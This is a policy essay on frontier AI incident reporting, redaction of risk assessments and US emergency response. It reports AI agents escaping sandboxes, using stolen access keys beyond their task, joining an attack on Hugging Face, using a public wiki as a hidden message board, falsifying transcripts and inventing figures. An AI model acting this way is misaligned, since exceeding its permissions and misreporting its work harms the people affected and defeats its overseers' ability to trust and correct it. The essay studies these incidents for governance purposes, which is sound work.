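Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. LexBlog summarizes the threshold for such a risk as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The breach fits well with one type of conduct the law lists, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the threshold.

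The clause on loss of control applies only if a frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury. It does not cover the OpenAI case because the agents caused no death or bodily injury, whether or not OpenAI lost control of them.

The clause on deception comes closest to applying. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. METR found that some agents had falsified their transcripts.

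California's stronger argument rests on the last condition, because small falsifications in a few transcripts do not clearly raise the risk of mass death. An opposing lawyer could reply that about 700 agents joined an attack they recognized was outside their task. The clause does not define how much additional risk is "material", so the state could defend either answer.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported in September 2025 that California's legislature had weakened the duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. New York's bill at that stage also covered events with only the potential for serious harm. That version might well have covered the Hugging Face breach, but later amendments moved the bill toward California's definition.

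State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the breach would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. His claim is plausible because SB 1047 had broader triggers, though he is defending his own work while running for Congress.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not the false police tip or the visa applications, which did not involve bypassing security or compromising confidential information.

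An incident below the reporting threshold can still break other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

### What the EU did with OpenAI's report

OpenAI reported the breach to the European Commission on time. A Commission spokesman confirmed the report on July 23, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* quotes him praising the company's cooperation. OpenAI has signed the whole Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

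It is less clear whether the Act itself required the notice. Its definition of "serious incident" was written for AI systems, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes some of its terms as undefined or vague. Stolen credentials are not obviously "serious harm to property". Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and one of the two models involved was still unreleased.

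Two smaller OpenAI incidents show the effect of this uncertainty. In the spring, its agents used a German wiki as a message board and targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on September 18 that OpenAI had sent the AI Office no formal report on either incident. It also reported that independent researchers had revealed the RubyGems activity. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit flaws. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret its duty to report narrowly.

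ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that the Commission's spokesman, discussing the wiki on September 7, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived. He may have been referring to the July notice about Hugging Face.

The EU's response became more forceful after the AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. By September 1, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October, it disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, explains that the two companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

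It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from OpenAI's notice, because the breach was already public when the Commission confirmed receiving the notice. The notice did give OpenAI's account to the AI Office, which could later demand more information. SB 53 gave no California agency that power. But the EU does not require an independent investigation after such a report, so the AI Office may still have to rely largely on what the companies tell it.

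### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara describes several of these gaps in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. He argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent people investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. The table pairs each of his recommendations with the gap it addresses, using examples from 2026.

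| Recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | Most triggers require harm, so OpenAI had no clear duty to report the warning signs of May and June |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Laws written mainly for released models may miss the stages in which most of these incidents happened |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | METR could examine OpenAI's agents but not how well the company had responded |
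| Require more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers | Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 but did not learn whose they were until July 20 |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Companies may delete logs after 90 days, while some incidents took longer to discover |
| Pilot safe harbors for early and candid reports | A company may expose itself to penalties by describing its own mistakes |
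| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed evaluations on July 7 after repairing the service but not explaining the agents' behavior |

The first two recommendations matter most, because the others do little about incidents that nobody has to report. They would also take the most work to follow, because agents in training constantly run into their limits.

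Tracing an agent to its developer is technically hard. A developer could require its agents to identify themselves to every service they contact, but an agent that is already ignoring its limits might ignore this requirement too. Searchable network logs would be more dependable, because a victim could send a developer a time and an internet address and quickly learn whether the traffic came from one of its agents.

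### OpenAI's disclosure framework and the FRONTIER Act

On September 16, two days before GovAI published its brief, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for telling the public about misalignment, partly in response to criticism over the German wiki activity. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI had not disclosed the activity because it did not consider it a security incident and had already reported similar behavior. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is meant to cover behavior that falls short of a breach.

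Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
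| Larger investigation, including complex cases that affect outsiders | None |

OpenAI assigned the Hugging Face breach to the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents that the public most needs to hear about may therefore have no reporting deadline. Complex investigations take time, but OpenAI could still promise a short first notice within days, as the EU's Code requires for serious incidents, and publish the explanation later.

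Each report is to describe what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behavior. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarizes the first six. In one incident, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without authorization. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. OpenAI cautioned that the six selected cases do not show how often such behavior occurs.

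These reports are better than no disclosure, and few laws would have required them. But the earliest case dated from October 2025, and OpenAI's staff decide which cases to publish. The framework gives employees who disagree no outside body to appeal to. OpenAI intends to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on proposals for reporting to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

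Congress could make such reports compulsory through the FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, lists the bill's main requirements for advanced AI developers as risk management, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments. Combining audits with incident reporting is promising because an auditor who can inspect a developer's logs might find incidents that the developer missed or did not report. A federal duty could also give developers nationwide the same reporting trigger and deadline. However, if Congress adopted a trigger like California's, a breach like the one at Hugging Face could also go unreported under the federal law.

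### When reporting pays

Even a well-written duty depends on companies admitting things that regulators might never discover. A company that considers only its own costs gains by reporting when

R < q × P

where R is the penalty for reporting, q is the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident, and P is the penalty for having concealed it. Both penalties include lawsuits and lost customers as well as fines.

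Suppose a developer finds that its agents copied another company's customer list. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $3 million. Concealing it would cost $12 million if discovered, and the developer puts the chance of discovery at 20 percent. Concealment therefore has an expected cost of $2.4 million, which is $600,000 less than reporting.

A legislature can make reporting cheaper than concealment in several ways. It can create a safe harbor that removes $1 million in fines for the reported incident, which would reduce R to $2 million. It can also improve detection by outsiders enough to raise q above 25 percent, or set the concealment penalty above $15 million.

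At a 20 percent chance of discovery, one fine at California's maximum of $1 million per violation adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment, far less than the $3 million cost of reporting. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover is a much stronger deterrent. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, it is $600 million, so even a 1 percent chance of paying it adds $6 million to the expected cost of concealment. This assumes that the company expects a fine close to the maximum and that it clearly had a duty to report. If the trigger for reporting is vague, its lawyers can argue that it concealed nothing.

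The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes another incentive in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. In the example, the prospect of losing a $5 million deposit would raise the expected cost of concealment to $3.4 million, enough to make reporting worthwhile without reducing any fine. IAPS also supports liability safe harbors as part of a regulatory system.

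The case for safe harbor is strongest for incidents that leave no trace outside the company. Outsiders found the activity on the German wiki and RubyGems because it took place on other people's sites. If the chance of discovery is only 1 percent, the expected penalty for concealing the incident in the example falls to $120,000, and reporting it might cost the developer more than that in legal fees alone. Whistleblower protections, which SB 53 includes, raise the chance of discovery for these incidents because employees are often the only people who know about them.

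Reporting rules don't help if the developer never notices the incident. Combining a safe harbor for reports with a severe penalty for known but unreported incidents could discourage monitoring, since the penalty doesn't apply to incidents the developer doesn't know about. Governments that require reporting therefore need to require monitoring too.

### Whether protection excuses negligence

The obvious objection to safe harbor is that it lets careless companies escape penalties. A developer could run agents with poor isolation and almost no monitoring, harm someone, report the incident promptly and avoid a fine. Its more careful competitors would have paid for safeguards and gained nothing.

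Product recalls are a partial model for reporting AI incidents. Chris Parker, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business whom Buie-Moltz quotes, compares AI incidents to defects that customers and regulators cannot see for themselves. Regulators need companies to disclose and correct these defects, and need credible consequences for companies that don't. US carmakers must tell the safety regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Even after reporting a defect, they must repair the affected cars for free, and injured drivers can still sue.

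Buie-Moltz notes that the analogy has limits, because a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part. An AI model may behave differently after its instructions or tools change, so a developer may be unable to show that it has fixed the problem. It could therefore be hard to grant protection fairly if it depends on a completed repair. Requiring the developer to carry out an agreed correction plan, similar to GovAI's last recommendation, would be more realistic.

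Aviation offers a better model for setting the conditions for reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of close calls and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, does not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

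Filing also gives the reporter limited protection if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days and the reporter has not been found in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

An AI safe harbor could copy most of these conditions. It could waive fines for a first, inadvertent incident that the developer reported promptly and corrected, without protecting reckless conduct or blocking victims' claims. Regulators would struggle to decide what counts as a repeat. OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September through a configuration error, after other models had reached it in July in a different way. A developer could lose its protection after one incident if regulators treated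 these as the same failure, but the limit on repeats would rarely apply if they counted every technical cause separately.

Confidentiality would also be weaker than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so even if a report about hundreds of coordinated agents left out the company's name, readers would soon work out which company it was. Companies would have to be protected mainly by legal limits on how others can use the report.

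### Candid reports in court

A useful incident report describes what failed, when staff noticed and which warnings they ignored. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A company expecting a lawsuit may therefore write a vague report even if no regulator would fine it.

Existing rules differ in how much they protect companies that report incidents. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that alone does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its copy. The European Commission's reporting template states that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the facts in the report could still help someone prove wrongdoing. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, warns that companies may face civil claims from affected users as well as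 fines.

CIRCIA goes further by barring courts from admitting as evidence a report or any drafts that a company created solely to prepare it. It also bars regulators from basing an enforcement action on information they obtained only through the report. Plaintiffs can still seek the original logs and emails and question the engineers.

This is a sensible compromise for AI incidents. Hugging Face could still prove what OpenAI's agents did to it, but it could not use OpenAI's summary of its own mistakes as evidence. The rule would disadvantage victims, especially small organizations that can't afford to search through thousands of transcripts. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the developer to give each victim a factual timeline of what happened on that victim's systems, which the victim could use in court.

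### Too many near misses

Broader reporting triggers create the opposite problem from concealment, because governments receive more reports than they can easily review. If five developers each had to report 2,000 blocked attempts by agents in a day, and each report took ten minutes to read, the government would need more than 200 full-time reviewers to read them all.

The voluntary sharing that the Frontier Model Forum prefers would avoid this, but companies would decide which warnings governments see. OpenAI's staff did not recognize the importance of the warnings they had in June. A law could instead require individual reports only for the most serious near misses, such as those in which an agent had already crossed one limit and a person or chance prevented harm. Developers could report routine blocked attempts as monthly totals, with a sample of cases for the government to check. This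 rule would have required an individual report for the June 27 message board but not for a single refused download.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system manages roughly 100,000 reports a year by screening them for urgent hazards and selecting only some for full analysis. The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to file. Totals from AI developers would have a similar weakness, since a company that improves its monitoring will find more near misses. If regulators or journalists ranked developers by these totals, developers could most easily improve their ranking by monitoring less carefully.

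## Publishing risk assessments without exposing dangerous information

Regulators use incident reports to learn what has gone wrong and risk assessments to judge what could go wrong next. In a risk assessment, a developer describes what harm a model could do and how far its safeguards reduce that harm. Developers publish these assessments mainly as system cards, which accompany a model's release, and risk reports, which can cover all of a company's models. Customers and researchers need candid assessments, but some of the details they need would also help someone plan an attack.

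### What the published documents contain

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares the models with danger thresholds. On automated AI research, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below the level of its own engineers, and METR's outside testing supported this. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known weapons but not novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, on tests of skills such as writing exploits for software flaws.

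Cards also identify the tests behind such judgments. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists five cybersecurity evaluations, including ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, has required broader risk reports since version 3 took effect in February. In the first, Anthropic assessed how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and its safeguards. The report is about 100 pages long, lists all Claude models and describes notable controls protecting their weights. One appendix appears in the contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these reports also explain why the company decided to continue developing and deploying its models.

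Publishing regularly lets readers see when a developer changes its assessment of a risk. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and of outside evaluators' role in it. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months.

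Under SB 53, a developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require it to send that text to anyone. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this prohibition might cover a redaction that makes the remaining text misleading.

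Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice give the regulator, the AI Office, a full report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market. They may redact this report only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing large-scale risks, and can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU therefore gives its regulator more information than California does, but guarantees the public less.

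### The case for publishing more

The argument for publishing more depends on three claims: outsiders can check only the information they have access to, developers benefit from understating risk, and the dangerous details can be separated from the rest of an assessment.

Outsiders can test a released model, but normally only with its safeguards on. They can't inspect its training or see how the company uses it internally. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers without this access could judge whether Anthropic's published argument was coherent, but were much less able to tell whether it was true.

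Developers have reasons to understate risk, since an alarming assessment could delay a release or bring in regulators. But they can also gain by exaggerating it, because warning that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws also advertises the model. They sometimes publish embarrassing findings too. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Such admissions are evidence of candor, but readers can't tell how many similar findings a company has left out.

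### Can the dangerous details be separated?

AI developers can often publish risk assessments without exposing dangerous information. For example, they can disclose that testers defeated a safeguard without publishing the prompts used. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials can likewise publish the definitions and criteria for government evaluations while withholding details useful in a cyberattack.

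A risk assessment's conclusion can help an attacker even when the details are withheld. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 described the model without safeguards, which is what a thief would have after stealing the weights. A foreign intelligence service could read the warning and decide that Mythos 5 was a better target than Opus 4.8.

Announcing which model is the most dangerous adds less risk if thieves can already work it out. Suppose a developer has four equally well-protected models, and a thief can make only one attempt, with a 2 percent chance of success. A thief who chose at random would have a 0.5 percent chance of getting the most dangerous model, and the announcement would raise that to 2 percent. But a competent thief might already be able to choose correctly four times in five, using prices, benchmark results and customers' experience. That thief's chance would be 1.6 percent,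 so the announcement would add only 0.4 percentage points. The developer could reduce the risk much more by improving security until only one attempt in 200 succeeded, which would lower the chance to 0.5 percent even if everyone knew which model was the most dangerous.

The objection is stronger for models that nobody outside the company has used. Anthropic's August report described an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company did not plan to release, and a thief couldn't have learned of that model from a public price list. The same was true of Astra when OpenAI first warned about its abilities. But outsiders have a strong interest in knowing about unreleased models, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

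Withholding a result can also reveal it. If a developer announces that five models are below a threshold and then publishes nothing about the sixth, readers will infer that the sixth crossed it. The position of a redaction can also be a clue. In the February report, the missing appendix comes between the sections on protection levels and weight security, so readers may guess that it concerns security. Developers can limit such clues by deciding what they will publish before they know the results.

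Numbers raise a similar problem. Suppose a safeguard fails in 0.5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it fails at least once in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Someone who read the failure rate would know that repeated attempts are likely to succeed. But if the developer closed an account after ten suspicious attempts, the chance of success would be about 5 percent per account, and publishing the rate would do much less harm. Publishing a separate rate for each method is more dangerous, because an attacker could start with the method that works best.

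So the claim holds well for methods and reasonably well for conclusions about released models, but not for some facts about unreleased ones. A developer could report those facts to a regulator immediately and publish them once it had secured the weights. Publication would need a deadline, perhaps 60 days after the report to the regulator, or the developer could keep a result secret by never finishing the security work.

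Developers have less reason to keep the thresholds themselves secret. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 published company policies included capability thresholds, so attackers and defenders can already read most of these developers' thresholds.

### Staged disclosure

In staged disclosure, a developer writes one full assessment and gives different readers different parts of it. Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants. The public summary would state that the model had crossed the developer's cybersecurity threshold, describe the safeguards in general terms and list the redactions. A confidential full report for regulators and outside reviewers would add the test design, detailed scores and failure rates for each method of attack. A classified annex would name the vulnerable software and include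 any intelligence about groups trying to exploit it.

A company can't classify its own report. US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a classified annex would mostly contain government findings, such as the results of classified testing by the NSA. This could leave other regulators with incomplete information. The EU's AI Office, for example, might be responsible for the same model but have no right to read the American annex.

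Too much material may also end up in the confidential report and the annex, because an employee could lose their job for letting a dangerous detail through but will probably face no consequences for redacting a harmless paragraph. Each redaction should therefore have an expiry date, after which the text becomes public unless someone gives a new reason to withhold it.

### Who could check the redactions

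Anthropic said it redacted text from its risk report on Mythos Preview if the text would increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." The commercial ground is easier to abuse, because the company has to weigh its own losses against a benefit to other people. Anthropic shares the full text with its internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and some external reviewers, whom it asks to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

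A reviewer can compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a risk report without publishing the sensitive information, although METR depended on Anthropic for access when it did this. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also covers the redactions in the public version.

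As GovAI explains, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The company therefore decides whether its own redactions are extensive enough to need checking. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. This reduces the conflict of interest if the trust is willing to use that power.

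Regulators could check redactions more independently. The AI Office can compare the full report it receives with the public summary, and California investigators could demand the text that developers must retain. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. Such an auditor could naturally check redactions too.

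Whoever reviews the redactions should be free to publish objections, such as that a redaction hides an unfavorable result rather than a dangerous method. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the full report later reached a court or the public, readers could use the fingerprint to confirm that the company had not rewritten it. The fingerprint would not show that the redactions were justified.

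### Two precedents for withholding details

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, a standard stand-in for people in flu research. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Vetted scientists were to receive those details so they could, for example, watch for the same mutations in wild birds.

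That arrangement failed because nobody had a system for choosing the scientists and sharing the details with them across borders. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system would be hard to create quickly, and favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March, the US board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

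Computer security has a more established system, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days. If a maker issues a fix in that time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. The deadline pressures makers that might otherwise leave flaws unfixed.

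| Case | What stayed secret | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka's H5N1 paper | Methods and mutations | About four and a half months after the board's public recommendation | *Nature* published it in full in May 2012 |
| Fouchier's H5N1 paper | Methods and mutations | About six months after the recommendation | *Science* published it in full in June 2012 |
| Flaw in the internet's address system, 2008 | How the flaw worked | More than three months before the coordinated fix and 13 days after it | The details leaked about two weeks before a planned talk |
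| Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors | The flaws' existence and details | About seven months from June 2017 | Speculation led the companies to publish six days early |

Intel told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team about Meltdown and Spectre before the news broke. AI developers could repeat this mistake if they set up a disclosure process among themselves and inform the government only when they inform the public.

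In 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. This shows attackers where to look, just as announcing that a model has crossed a threshold, even without details, shows thieves which model to target. The team accepted this risk so that companies further down the supply chain would know a fix was needed.

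The two precedents suggest different treatment for different AI findings. Details of a software flaw lose most of their value to attackers once users have installed a fix, so a temporary delay in publication works well. A pathogen cannot be patched, so delay only postpones the danger. A method of defeating a safeguard is more like a software flaw, because a developer that runs the model can block the method before describing it. Instructions that a model gave for making a pathogen would remain dangerous even after such a block, so it may never be safe to publish them.

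### The framework the White House kept secret

The US government has faced the same choice with its own evaluations. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing an NSA-led group to design a framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials finished the framework by August 1 and told a handful of companies on August 4 that they would not publish it. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, the White House did not respond when asked why.

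The government gave reasons only after Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group sued on September 1, arguing that the public was entitled to know the framework's contents, participants and legal basis. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

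On October 30, the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the grounds for each group of records:

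| Record | Reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; protection for internal advice and deliberations |
| Draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | Protection for internal advice and deliberations |
| 28 messages about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

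The government claimed that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not reasonably separate any part of them for release. Some secrecy is easy to justify, because developers who knew the exact tests could train models to pass them, and a list of early users would show hackers whom to target. But a seven-page framework probably contains something publishable, such as the definition of a covered model. The government claimed no national security reason for withholding the draft order. A judge could read the records privately and rule on the government's claims, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed.

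Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. In its view, the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. But the column concedes that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The White House had previewed it with selected companies and generally excluded smaller and open-source developers, who could be at a disadvantage if they don't know what reviewers expect. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the framework was becoming a "de facto licensing regime".

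De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some test methods should be classified but proposes publishing the criteria and outcomes. For decades, US export rules have set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials have kept their assessment methods secret. She also proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Such figures matter more because, she writes, the administration reportedly told the center now called CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments.

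De Mooy's proposal is more persuasive than the arguments for complete secrecy or complete publication. A developer has to know whether the rules apply to its model, but it can find out without seeing the test questions. A published threshold would do little to help an attacker break into the model.

### Who should see what

The same approach can be applied to the contents of a developer's risk assessment and to the rules a government uses to review it.

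| Item | Audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold result for a released model | Everyone, at release | Customers need it, and a thief could probably guess it |
| Threshold result for an unreleased model | Regulator immediately; public once the weights are secure or a fixed deadline passes | The result may point a thief to an unknown model, but the public needs to know about internal risks |
| Capability score | Everyone for the overall score; reviewers for the test questions | The score allows comparisons, while the questions would help developers train for the test |
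| Safeguard failure rate | Everyone for the overall rate; regulator and reviewers for each method's rate | Users can judge the protection without learning which attack works best |
| Attack details that a developer can fix | Affected developers and reviewers first; public after the fix | Others can learn from the attack once it no longer works |
| Attack details with no fix, such as pathogen instructions | Cleared officials and the few specialists who need them | The information stays dangerous after the investigation ends |
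| Incident timeline | Victims and regulator immediately; public soon afterwards, without unpatched flaws or personal data | Victims can protect themselves, and other developers can look for the same failure |
| Controls protecting model weights | General description for everyone; full details for regulator and reviewers | Reviewers need to test the controls, but a full description would help a thief plan |
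| Government criteria and legal authority for a review | Everyone | Developers need to know the rules, and the public needs to know whether officials have the power to enforce them |
| List of redactions and their reasons | Everyone; reviewers also see the missing text | Readers can see how much is missing, and reviewers can object to unjustified secrecy |

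## What national security agencies do in an AI emergency

Some of the officials cleared to read a developer's most sensitive findings would also have to act on them in an emergency. In the United States, these officials work for at least six bodies, each responsible for part of the response. As of early December 2026, the government had not published a plan naming the body that takes charge when a developer can't contain an incident alone.

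### Who does what

| Body | Normal job | What it could add in an AI emergency | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Protects civilian federal networks and helps companies that run critical infrastructure | Warnings and technical help for victims | Its directives bind only civilian federal agencies |
| NSA, including its SI Security Center | Collects foreign electronic intelligence; protects military and classified networks | Knowledge of foreign hackers; secret tests of models' hacking abilities | Little authority over private networks inside the country |
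| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department | Investigates crime and foreign spying | Warrants to search or seize servers | Its job is to find a culprit, and there may not be one |
| CAISSI | Tests frontier models | Knowledge of how a model behaves | Very small budget; no permanent head |
| Defense department | Runs the armed forces and oversees the NSA | Military cyber units | Wants to use the same models |
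| SI Force | Coordinates federal policy on AI | Access to the president and to all the other bodies | No statutory authority |

The FBI's role has recently become more organized. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a group, including the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division, that the department created with an October 13 memo and announced on November 5. The group coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the SI Force. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, which should keep two offices from separately investigating the same break-in.

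But the task force also recommends enforcement priorities. A developer that asks the FBI for help with its own AI agents would be seeking it from colleagues of the people who decide whether to charge the developer. US computer-crime law generally requires that someone intended the unauthorized access, which would be hard to prove in a control incident, but a cautious lawyer might still delay the first call to the FBI.

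CAISSI probably has the most relevant expertise, but it has little money and unstable leadership. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials also told the AP that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others hope it will bring more money. In an emergency, closeness to the White House would speed up decisions, but only if CAISSI could still report unwelcome test results.

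### The SI Force

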